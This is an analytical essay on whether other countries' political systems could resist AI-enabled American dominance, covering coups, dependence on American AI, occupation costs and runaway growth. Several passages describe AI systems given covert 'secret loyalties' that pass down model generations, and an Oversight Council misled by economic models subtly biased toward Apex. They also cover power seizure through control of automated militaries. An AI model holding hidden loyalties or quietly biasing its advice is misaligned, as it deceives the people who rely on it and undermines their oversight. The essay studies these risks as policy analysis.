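# Would Other Countries' Political Systems Protect Them from AI-Enabled American Dominance?

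## The scenario and the terms of the question

AI-enabled American dominance is a hypothetical outcome in which an American government, or a small group that controls one, uses a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) to dictate terms to other countries. One can study it without believing that any government wants it. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that American companies dominate the world's AI infrastructure and leading models. Several of these companies are openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental work. The United States might have such systems well before anyone else, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), because it starts with several advantages and a small lead may compound into a large one.

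If American democracy failed, other countries would still have their own political systems, meaning their own ways of choosing, limiting and removing rulers, such as elections, courts, parties and control of the armed forces. Germany would still have its Bundestag and Japan its Diet. That is a reason to expect the failure to stop at the American border, though people disagree about how much protection these systems would give.

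Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition and treat power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Power concentration then means that a small group gains the ability to make important decisions without effective checks. They call it "extreme" only when the group severely disempowers most people and entrenches itself so deeply that nobody can reverse it. A US-led AI-enabled dominance project (a "dominance project" for short) would be an effort to use an AI lead to get that kind of power over other countries. It succeeds in subordinating a country when that country's government can no longer refuse American demands on important matters, even if the country still holds elections.

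### Two steps

For a small group to run such a project, power has to concentrate inside the United States and then reach other countries. Rose Hadshar invented a scenario with both steps for *Extreme power concentration*, an article published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies how advanced AI might change society.

The scenario starts in 2029, when an American company, Apex AI, builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists do. This sets off an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and each generation helps build a better one sooner. Rivals, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. Fearing that China will take the lead, the American government creates Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight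 Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox AI, which would give one firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology that is subtly biased towards Apex, forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, other nations have stagnated, and Project Fortress decides, among other things, which countries receive AI assistance. The executives could seize the council outright and dictate terms to the rest of the world, but they don't need to.

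Nearly all of Hadshar's scenario takes place in Washington. She explains how the president loses and why the public goes along, but she never mentions foreign parliaments, courts or armies, and she covers the second step in a couple of sentences. Her figures also leave other countries more room to act than one might expect. 80,000 Hours notes that no country today produces more than a quarter of world output. If the United States starts from a quarter and triples its output while everyone else's stays the same, it ends up with half. That would give it enormous leverage, but the countries producing the other half could, in principle, act together.

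Hadshar herself says the second step may be hard. Even the most powerful government today does not make all the important decisions, she writes, so there may be "a long path" between seizing one institution and deciding everything that matters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) had described a shorter path earlier, in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that very rapid AI development might leave one country dominant over all the others, and that whoever then took that country in a coup could effectively control the rest of the world. I think these claims are consistent, because the length of the path depends on how big the country's lead is when the group takes over.

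The steps can also come in the other order, with an elected American government coming to dominate other countries and a small group capturing that government later. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson warns of a "single point of failure" in this case, because if the United States dominates the globe and its political system then fails, the failure is global. A country's dominance would not automatically belong to the people who ran the winning project. In *Superintelligence 7*, written for an online reading group, KatjaGrace (2014) found it plausible that the United States could have used its brief monopoly on the atomic bomb to dominate the world, but thought that any small group involved would have struggled to do the same. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a small group would have needed many of them to go along. If AI replaced such workers, the group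 would no longer need their cooperation.

### Who would be in charge

What foreigners would face depends a good deal on who runs the project. If an elected government runs it, foreigners have no vote in American elections, and American voters who gain from foreign concessions have little reason to object to them. Still, Congress can withhold money, courts can strike down orders, and a foreign government that dislikes one president can wait for the next. An elected government can also make a credible commitment, which is a promise others believe because breaking it would hurt the government or be impossible. A treaty that Congress and the courts will defend is more credible than a speech, though a later government may want to get out of it.

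An American government that has escaped its checks would be harder for other countries to deal with. Davidson and colleagues describe a head of state who replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person, and so needs no human supporters. A threatened country could no longer rely on the Americans it would normally appeal to, such as a sceptical senator or a general who might refuse an order. It also couldn't count on waiting for a new leader, because the ruler may never leave.

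Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead in AI. He thought a healthy lead would leave time for safety work, and he feared that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could make totalitarian rule last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this fear reasonable but answers that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators inside the United States. An ally that accepts American leadership because it trusts the current government is therefore also relying on every later one.

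Company executives would enter other countries as suppliers. Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties, where a chief executive tells the company's AI systems to make the next generation covertly loyal, that generation does the same to its successor, and eventually such systems run inside the military. They are mainly concerned with a coup at home, but a firm that sells the same model to foreign ministries would export the same loyalty. Executives are also vulnerable because they own data centres but have no army. In KatjaGrace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with stealing the world's resources. The American government is best placed to confiscate them, so a company-led project would probably have to win over the state or capture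 it. Hadshar, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, allows for a mixture in which a central committee of officials and executives, such as her Oversight Council, makes the decisions.

### Three ways across a border

Force is the most direct channel. It ranges from cyberattacks to a strike that disarms the other side. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. A reference entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, adds that what counts as one depends on the situation. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction.

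A political system can do little directly against force, though it determines who commands the army, which alliances the country joins and how much hardship the public will accept to resist. The strongest direct obstacle to force is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Rendall and colleagues report an ongoing dispute about whether it would last. Some analysts worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them.

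Under economic and technical dependence, the American government or an American company can coerce another country without weapons by threatening to withhold something it cannot replace, such as chips, cloud computing or frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). Allies had some experience of this in June 2026, when Washington forced the withdrawal of some American models. A political system offers more protection here, provided it acts early. A legislature can pay for data centres, require ministries to keep a second supplier, or promote open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, so the maker cannot switch them off. Voters are a less certain defence, because they may punish a leader who gives in to foreign pressure but may equally punish one whose defiance closes factories.

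Elite coordination is cooperation across borders among political leaders, party networks, company heads and wealthy investors, and it relies more on offers than on threats. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects strong actors to make deals, giving others what they want in exchange for a free hand, and to poison public opinion against their opponents. Robot armies are not the main thing she imagines. She worries that the top players will have enough money to buy off the people who could oppose them, and that those people will struggle to tell ordinary backroom dealing from a permanent loss of power. She was talking mostly about elites in general, but a foreign cabinet could receive the same offers.

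Elections, courts and a free press are much better suited to this problem than to the other two, since they exist partly to expose and replace corrupt leaders. But ministers, publishers and party leaders are also the people most likely to get the offers. Hadshar describes an America where elections continue but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using biased AI systems that large technology companies run. If foreign parties bought the same systems, they could have the same problem without anyone threatening them.

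### What may matter more than democracy

Asking whether "other democracies" would hold out sorts countries by regime type, which may be the wrong way to sort them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* even counts democracy as a source of risk, because persuasive AI could manipulate voters on a large scale. It lists being a middle power as a separate risk, because a middle power would lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automated much of its economy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the term "middle power" is contested. A workable definition is a country with real economic or military weight that does not build the most advanced AI, such as Germany, Japan, Canada or Brazil.

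France has nuclear weapons, but its neighbour Germany does not. North Korea, a dictatorship, has a nuclear deterrent against invasion that Costa Rica, a stable democracy without an army, lacks.

Alliances are harder to assess. NATO protects its members against outsiders, but much of that protection is American, so it offers less against the United States itself. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country sides with a superpower and hopes that it wins the AI race. Even if the superpower wins, avoids a major war and keeps control of its AI, the smaller ally has no recourse if the superpower later violates its sovereignty. An alliance among the smaller countries would not depend on the goodwill of the state they feared.

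Some countries control a bottleneck in the supply chain. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, but according to Stead and Hobbs its chipmaker TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Davidson, writing for Forethought, wants these countries to trade what they supply for guaranteed access to frontier AI, and to turn towards China if that fails. He wants them to start bargaining early because their leverage lasts only while the United States needs their goods.

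The last feature is dependence on American technology. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and *Sovereign AI* treats this as a continuum. Most countries are probably towards the dependent end because, by Stead and Hobbs's count, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

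A country can be strong in one of these features and weak in another. Britain has nuclear weapons but relies heavily on American technology, while Taiwan makes the chips but has no nuclear deterrent of its own. A country could be fairly safe from invasion and still have to give in to a threat to turn off its software.

### When many states fail together

Having many separate states is reassuring partly because it seems unlikely that all of them would give way. How unlikely that is depends on how independent their outcomes are. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten states has a 30% chance of becoming subordinate, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten become subordinate is then 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

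The states could also share a common cause of failure, which is one event or dependence that weakens many countries at once. In this example, it has a 20% chance of occurring, and all ten states become subordinate if it does. If it doesn't, they face the same separate risks as before. The chance that all ten become subordinate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.000006, or just over 20%, which is roughly 34,000 times higher than without the common cause.

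The chance of losing all ten states stays at about 20% even if the common cause doesn't raise each state's individual risk from 30% to 44%. If each state's separate risk is lowered to 12.5%, its total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30% again. An analyst who studied the countries one at a time would find the same 30% in each and could miss the danger completely. Adding countries doesn't help much either. With twenty independent states, the chance of losing them all falls to about one in 29 billion, but with the common cause it remains about 20%.

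So having separate states protects the world only to the extent that their failures are independent. Even then, it doesn't protect each state's citizens very well. If ten states each had an independent 30% risk of failing, the chance that all of them would stay free is under 3%. A real common cause would also affect states less evenly than this one, since whatever brought down Canada might not bring down China. But there are several possible common causes. Every country outside the United States would face the same decisive strategic advantage, many rely on the same three cloud companies, and the same investors could make offers in a dozen capitals.

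### Five views and what divides them

Five answers to the question compete, and each depends on something different being true.

- Other democracies would remain independent checks. This requires their failures to be mostly separate, and it requires enough of them to resist in time.
- A large enough AI lead would make political systems irrelevant. For that, AI progress has to feed on itself long enough for the leader to outgrow the world, meaning that one country comes to produce almost all world output without conquest, or to gain a decisive military advantage.
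- Diffusion and nuclear weapons would prevent dominance. Here the issue is how quickly others can copy or catch up with the leader, and whether a second strike stays possible.
- The United States would restrain itself. That depends on whether American institutions hold, and on whether Washington can make promises that bind later governments.
- Elites would spread concentrated power across borders. This is right only if enough foreign leaders and investors expect to gain more from joining than from resisting.

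Much of the disagreement is about AI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Supporters of the dominance doctrine believe the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing geopolitical order, largely because they expect slower progress and no weapon that lets one actor prevail over all others. Supporters of the extinction doctrine believe humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence, in which case no country, including the United States, would dominate. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, likewise treats the geopolitical effects as dependent on how the technology develops.

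Slow AI progress would weaken the case that political systems become irrelevant, but it would weaken the case about elites much less. Hadshar remains worried about worlds without a big intelligence explosion. She told 80,000 Hours that influence over what people know and believe takes time to build into power, so it may matter more when AI progress is slow.

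## The view that other democracies would remain independent checks

People who seized power in Washington would gain no legal authority in Berlin, Tokyo or Brasília. German police answer to German ministers, Japanese taxes go to the Japanese treasury, and Brazilian judges can convict a politician whom Washington wants acquitted, as they did in 2025. To rule these countries as well, the group would have to overcome each country's voters, courts, police, army and tax system.

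The way coups work makes this harder than it may sound. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds by making soldiers expect it to succeed. Soldiers don't want to kill each other, and they want to end up on the winning side. So the plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and wait. If nobody objects, even officers who dislike the new ruler go along, because they think everyone else has. Very small forces can take a state this way, since they don't have to defeat the rest of the army. Davidson and colleagues mention 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana in 1981.

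A junta that seized power in the United States would gain control of the American bases in Germany and Japan, which would give it a foothold in both countries. But a German general who heard that the junta controlled the Pentagon would have no reason to expect German colleagues to obey it, because the general's superiors, pay and legal duties would not have changed.

### Law and taxes on a state's own soil

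A government can tax, inspect and, as a last resort, confiscate property on its territory, whoever owns it. Davidson explains in his essay for Forethought why this could matter even if all the best AI is American. AI creates economic value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, experts' know-how and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. He adds that the makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the gains, and that competition between AI companies selling similar products would push prices down. A car factory in Bavaria would still add to German output, and the German government could still tax it, even if an American company owned all its robots.

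This argument is weaker if one company has a monopoly, since that company could charge customers nearly as much as they gain. It is also weaker for computing than for factories. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the chips that train and run AI, in May 2025, and China had 15%. That leaves about 10% for everyone else, including countries that aren't democracies. A German court could close a data centre in Frankfurt but couldn't order one in Texas to keep serving German customers.

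80,000 Hours therefore proposes building data centres in democracies other than the United States, so that more actors can run AI systems. Davidson suggests that a government help a frontier company build a secure data centre on its soil in return for guaranteed access to the company's models. He thinks the company would also benefit by gaining a stronger position against its own government. His example is Anthropic, which he says the American government threatened to destroy when the company insisted that nobody use its AI for legal mass surveillance.

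He doesn't recommend that middle powers build frontier models of their own. He told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that he expects more than proportional returns from concentrating chips in one large project, and that no army will want a model half as intelligent as the best one. But a host country without its own models gets less independence from a data centre than its size might suggest. The state can seize the building and the chips, but not next year's model or the engineers who maintain this year's, and the American owner remains subject to American law. If the company left, the host could still run open-weight models on the chips, which would at least keep its ministries working. A reader of Davidson's essay raised the more basic problem that most middle powers are poorly placed to build data centres on a massive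 scale.

### Recognition and refuge

Other governments could also refuse to recognise an unlawful American government. They could expel its ambassadors, freeze its assets and reject its extradition requests, and their courts could treat its decrees as void. Coups do seem to harm a country's economy. *Political Fragility* (Tucker and Aya, 2026), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that a coup can reduce economic growth by around 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by around five points in total over the following five years. Sanctions are an important cause of the damage in many of the cases it covers, and most of the damage comes through lower private consumption and investment.

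An American regime would probably suffer less from sanctions. Most countries that have coups are much poorer and depend on the countries that punish them, whereas Germany and Japan would be sanctioning a country that supplies their cloud computing and much of their defence. A regime with very fast AI-driven growth might hardly notice losing two percentage points of it.

Refusing recognition is also difficult when there is no obvious moment to do it. Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law. Venezuela had been a healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but it's hard to say exactly when it stopped being a democracy. More than fifty governments eventually recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president in 2019,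 but Nicolás Maduro kept the army's support and stayed in office.

Refuge for American opponents may be worth more than recognition. An American judge, journalist or AI engineer who fled to Canada could publish evidence, advise foreign governments and keep an opposition going. During the Second World War the Norwegian and Dutch governments worked from London, and in 1943 more than 7,000 Danish Jews escaped to Sweden, which was possible because Germany had conquered neither Britain nor Sweden. 80,000 Hours points out that a single global hegemon would face no external threat, so even one independent democracy would make a difference. But exiles usually need people at home who can act on what they say, and a ruler who no longer depends on those people has less to fear from what exiles say.

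Foreigners might do more good before a coup than after it. Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups, including officials from trusted foreign governments, to have the same access to the most powerful AI as the head of state and AI company executives, or at least to be able to monitor how others use it. A president could dismiss American inspectors but not those sent by Japan, for example. But the United States would have to let foreign inspectors in while its own checks still worked.

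### Why Davidson wants strong middle powers

Davidson admits he is biased, since he lives in Britain and doesn't want it to become a supplicant, but he also gives impartial reasons for keeping middle powers strong. One is the risk of a single point of failure. He also thinks many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one, so keeping more of them strong may mean more democracy.

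He expects these countries to care how America is governed, because they will want several AI companies competing to sell them cheap access and will expect a democratic America to be a better ally. He also favors political experiment, since nobody knows how to govern a society in which AI does most of the work, and countries with different laws could learn from each other. Middle powers might also, he adds, press the United States and China to slow down reckless development. He thinks that when many parties bargain, they tend to appeal to shared moral norms, which pushes agreements towards their better values.

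The argument about American democracy seems the weakest of these. Democracies have often been content with useful dictators. Portugal, for example, was a founding member of NATO under António Salazar. A country that mainly wants cheap, reliable AI might accept an American autocrat who supplied it. The argument from experiment is better, but it assumes that countries can choose their own rules. If ministries everywhere run on the same American model, much of what countries try will be the same.

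Davidson also gives counterarguments. A world with more strong powers is more likely to have wars. Competition may push countries to race towards dangerous technologies or to hand power to misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue the goals its makers intended. Preventing harm from technologies that favour the attacker, such as bioweapons, is also harder when more countries have them. And his plan involves alerting governments to superintelligence, which could make it arrive sooner.

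80,000 Hours accepts that concentrating power in one country could reduce some of these dangers, but argues that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce them too, and that the struggle for dominance might make them worse in the meantime. The objections also apply much more to some kinds of strength than to others. A German bioweapons programme would make the world more dangerous, but independent courts, a healthy tax base and a contract for AI access mostly wouldn't. Davidson's plan for bargaining with Washington is riskier in this respect because it includes threats to switch sides.

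### What the coup record covers

These democracies may be more robust against some threats than others. Davidson and colleagues count over 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010 and say, relying on the IMF paper *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), that mature democracies have rarely had them. Their explanation is that soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. On AXRP, Davidson was less confident about executive coups, and gave Hungary as a recent example of a democracy whose leader had gradually removed the checks on his power.

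A country whose own generals can't overthrow its government wouldn't necessarily withstand an outside power. This record covers internal seizures of power, and the explanation for it is that soldiers won't turn on their own government. That doesn't show whether they could defeat a foreign army.

The history of older democracies provides a rough test of this view. The American Interest's *Resilient Democracies* (2018) defines democracy minimally, as a system in which governments can lose power at elections. By that standard, Belgium became a lasting democracy in 1830, the Netherlands and Switzerland in 1848, France in 1870, Norway in 1884, Denmark in 1901 and Sweden in 1917. The last breakdown from within in any of these countries was Napoleon III's seizure of power in France in 1851. These dates disregard the German occupations in the two world wars.

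That exception matters a great deal here because none of the seven countries broke down from within once they had become democracies in this sense, but Germany overran five of them within eleven weeks in the spring of 1940. Sweden and Switzerland escaped, though it would be hard to argue that this was because they were more democratic than Norway. Seven countries and one aggressor make a small sample, but a prediction of how these countries would fare against Germany based on their domestic records would have been wrong about five of them. In France, the defeat then brought down the political system from inside, when parliament voted 569 to 80 to give Marshal Pétain full powers.

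Established democracies did much better against non-military foreign pressure. In *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017) argue that even the Great Depression and the success of totalitarian movements did little to undermine established democracies, while new and fragile ones broke down. This is a good reason to think American propaganda, or the example of an American strongman, wouldn't be enough to turn the Netherlands into a dictatorship.

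All five occupied countries became democracies again, so in a sense their political systems outlasted the occupation. But they needed foreign armies to free them, and a power that dominated the whole world would leave no such armies. Occupation can also change a political system permanently. Germany and Japan, which any coalition of independent democracies would need, adopted their present constitutions under foreign occupation.

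### Occupation without local help

An occupier still has to govern, and this has usually taken a lot of resources unless local people helped. In Denmark they did at first. The Danish government stayed in office after the invasion, Danish police and civil servants kept working, and the country even held a parliamentary election in March 1943. Germany got food and order with relatively little effort. Denmark was still subordinate, because its government could not refuse Germany's most important demands and keep governing. In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, the government refused Germany's demand for the death penalty for saboteurs. It stopped functioning, and Germany had to impose martial law.

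Domestic rulers have had the same problem. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that people stopped cooperating. The country couldn't function without them, and the government handed power back to a more democratic regime. Rulers who last tend to avoid this. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research on authoritarian rule and finds that it endures by combining targeted repression with subtler methods. Manipulating information takes fewer resources than open violence, and early threats and harassment deter wider opposition. An occupier could use these methods too, but it would need a large staff who spoke the language, followed the local news and knew whom to threaten.

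AI could provide that staff, and eventually the police as well. Military planners' rule of thumb is that an occupation needs about twenty soldiers and police for every thousand inhabitants. For Germany's 84 million people, that makes 1.68 million, more than the entire active-duty American military. At 1,800 hours a year each, roughly the average for an American worker, they would work about 3 billion hours. Davidson and colleagues quote a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate today and could cost less than $1 once production scales up. If robots could do the job, they would cost about $54 billion a year at today's rate and $3 billion at $1 an hour, in a country that produces several trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year. This leaves out weapons, transport and losses, and robots can't yet replace soldiers or police officers. But it suggests that the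 cost of manpower, which has protected large unwilling populations, might not protect them for much longer.

Automation would also remove the people who might refuse orders abroad, as it would at home. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could use loyal drones and robots against uprisings. If an occupier did the same, an American soldier who refused to fire on a crowd in Hamburg, or a local official who deliberately delayed paperwork, would do little to stop it. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines do all the work, people have no valuable labour to withhold, so strikes lose their force.

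Full automation won't happen all at once, and until it is complete some people will be able to resist by refusing to work. Engineers at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, have knowledge that an occupier would badly want. They could withhold it, and that would matter until an AI worked it out independently. The occupier's robots would also have to get past the defending army first.

An automated defending army may itself be a weakness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on an automated military can give the attacker control of it, while most other attacks would only destroy it. Secret loyalties built into the AI could also give an attacker control. Davidson thinks a plotter would need to control only 10% of a country's military AI systems if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He was discussing domestic coups,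 but a foreign government that had planted the loyalties could use them just as well. The loyalty of human soldiers, which explains why mature democracies have had so few coups, would then be no help. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers, and for Germany or Japan it would matter that the providers weren't all American.

### An autocracy under the same pressure

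An autocrat can refuse an American demand without a parliamentary majority, and he won't lose an election if sanctions close factories. He can also decide quickly. Davidson told Gultasli that AI might make crises unfold ten times faster, so as much would happen while a democratic government spent a day deciding as now happens in ten. Davidson hopes AI advisers and negotiators could help democracies keep up, with elected leaders still making the final decisions.

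But if one autocrat held power, the United States would have only one person to win over. The German Bundestag has 630 members, so a concession that needs its approval takes up to 316 votes. Party leaders can deliver most of those votes, so the United States would have to bribe or frighten far fewer than 316 people, but journalists may find out and the opposition can campaign against the deal at the next election. An autocrat can sign away a port in private. He may also be easier to replace with someone more obliging. If a German chancellor falls, the same Bundestag elects the next one, whereas the fall of a personal dictator may bring to power a general who has made a deal with the United States. This is less true of an autocracy like China, where a large ruling party can choose a successor.

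The rarity of coups in mature democracies does give them some protection. Outsiders who want to control a country cheaply have sometimes paid for a coup instead of an invasion. Davidson's example is the original "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged for the local military to seize power. That method requires officers willing to overthrow their own government, and Denmark and Japan have far fewer of them than the poor countries where it worked. An autocrat could protect himself from such officers by replacing them with machines, but unless his country could build the machines, he would have to trust a foreign supplier, quite possibly an American one.

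## The view that a large enough AI lead would make political systems irrelevant

A country could also dominate the others without occupying them. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025) describes how the country that led in AI might grow so much faster than the rest that it eventually produced more than 99% of world output. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage, and Davidson thinks it could get there without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. If the United States did this, there would be no American order for a German court to strike down and no collaborator for Brazilian voters to vote out.

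The argument starts with economic growth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this essay includes automating physical as well as mental work. Today, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. After AGI, it could spend that output on chips and robots that do people's work. These would produce more output, some of which would buy more chips and robots. Growth would become superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising.

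Davidson admits that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, they expect a few percentage points at best, comparable to the effect of earlier general-purpose technologies. Some theoretical work supports him. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that output becomes infinite at a finite date in one model of an economy, where accumulating data leads to full automation. The proof doesn't show that the real economy resembles the model.

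### What a lead is worth

Suppose two countries both grow at a constant rate g. The leader's output at time t is Ae^(gt), and a follower that reaches each level of output L years later produces Ae^(g(t − L)). The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is e^(gL), which doesn't change over time. At 3% growth, a country that is one year ahead produces about 3% more than the follower, both now and a century later.

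Now suppose that growth accelerates towards a date T, with output equal to C/(T − t), where C is a constant. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is 10% a year when T is ten years away and 100% a year when T is one year away. The follower produces C/(T − t + L), so the leader is ahead by a ratio of 1 + L/(T − t), which grows without limit as T approaches. For a follower one year behind, the numbers are:

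| Time left before T | Leader's output (ten years before T = 1) | Time it takes to double | Leader's output divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 5 years | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 10 | 6 months | 2 |
| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 100 | 18 days | 11 |
| About four days | 980 | Under two days | 99 |

For most of this history the follower does quite well. While the leader's output rises tenfold, its ratio to the follower's output rises only from 1.1 to 2. The leader gains most of its dominance in the last five weeks, and only if growth keeps accelerating through about ten doublings of output, until the whole economy doubles in less than two days. If the acceleration stops a year before T, the leader is ahead but produces far less than 99% of total output.

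Davidson gets a large ratio with slower growth by assuming a much longer lead. If one country's output is 50% bigger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the smaller one is 14 years behind. If it is still 14 years behind when output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, and its output is 128 times as large. The ratio depends on how many doublings fit into the lead, and 14 years is a very generous assumption for AI, where people usually measure leads in months.

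### Where the curve breaks

Curves of this kind have failed before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow later in the 1960s. The curve fitted the past well but failed in the decades before the predicted date, and the claim that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world depends on that final part of the curve.

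Hardly anyone who uses these models expects infinite output. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains one reason the curve would break. When AI systems help build better AI systems, each round of improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, for example, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large each improvement is. For that to happen, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any date T, as when a quantity A grows at the rate A log(A). A leader would still pull away, because the growth rate would keep rising, but there would be no date by which this had to happen.

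Factories have a generation time too, since a robot factory needs machine tools, steel and electricity before it can make the parts for another. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly once a year. *The industrial explosion* reaches a similar figure for robot factories that use current physical technology. It expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises output tenfold within a few years.

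Output that doubled every year would be growing extremely fast by historical standards, but not fast enough to turn a short lead into dominance. If growth accelerated to that rate and stayed there, a one-year lead would give the leader twice the follower's output, and a six-month lead about 1.4 times. A ratio of 99 would require a lead of more than six and a half years. To reach that ratio with a six-month lead, output would have to double about every four weeks.

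Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it. *The industrial explosion* describes a last stage in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. If the lead is a matter of months, the economic argument seems to depend on that stage, or on something equally fast, and not just on robots that build robots.

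If growth stops accelerating but continues, the ratio between the leader and the follower settles at a fixed level. If growth stops altogether, the follower catches up, because it reaches the same ceiling a little later.

### From a quarter of world output to nearly all of it

The calculation so far treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded among themselves, they would be the larger economic unit, and under superexponential growth they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

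He thinks AI could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and other countries still produced 92% of world output at the end of it.

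The United States could also count its allies' output. Together with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, it already produces just over half of world output. Davidson considers the risk that this would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. He thinks a common ideology or credible commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid part of its economy to break away. That government power would not protect allies from each other. The United States already makes up almost half of this bloc, so any gain from AI could give it the majority it would need to outgrow the rest.

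No country is self-sufficient. An American government that cut off trade would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might reduce output everywhere to a third, leaving the American share unchanged, and he says a few weeks of slower growth may seem acceptable in exchange for dominance. But if output doubled once a year, recovering from such a loss would take about nineteen months. A government that still faced House elections every two years might hesitate to accept that. It could instead decouple gradually, which Davidson considers more plausible.

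He finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the answers they buy, and engineers can take a robot apart to copy it. To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer, against the wishes of the companies competing for those sales.

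Davidson therefore concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world, "but only if it makes a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely scenario is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. In the other scenario, a small group stages a coup in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. Such a group could block trade without worrying about voters or companies. On this account, other countries get much of their protection from American disunity, and would lose it if power became concentrated in Washington.

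The same reasoning might favour a company, which is easier to coordinate than a country. Davidson supposes that a firm with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the firm doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He thought this unlikely, but later said it was more plausible than he had first believed.

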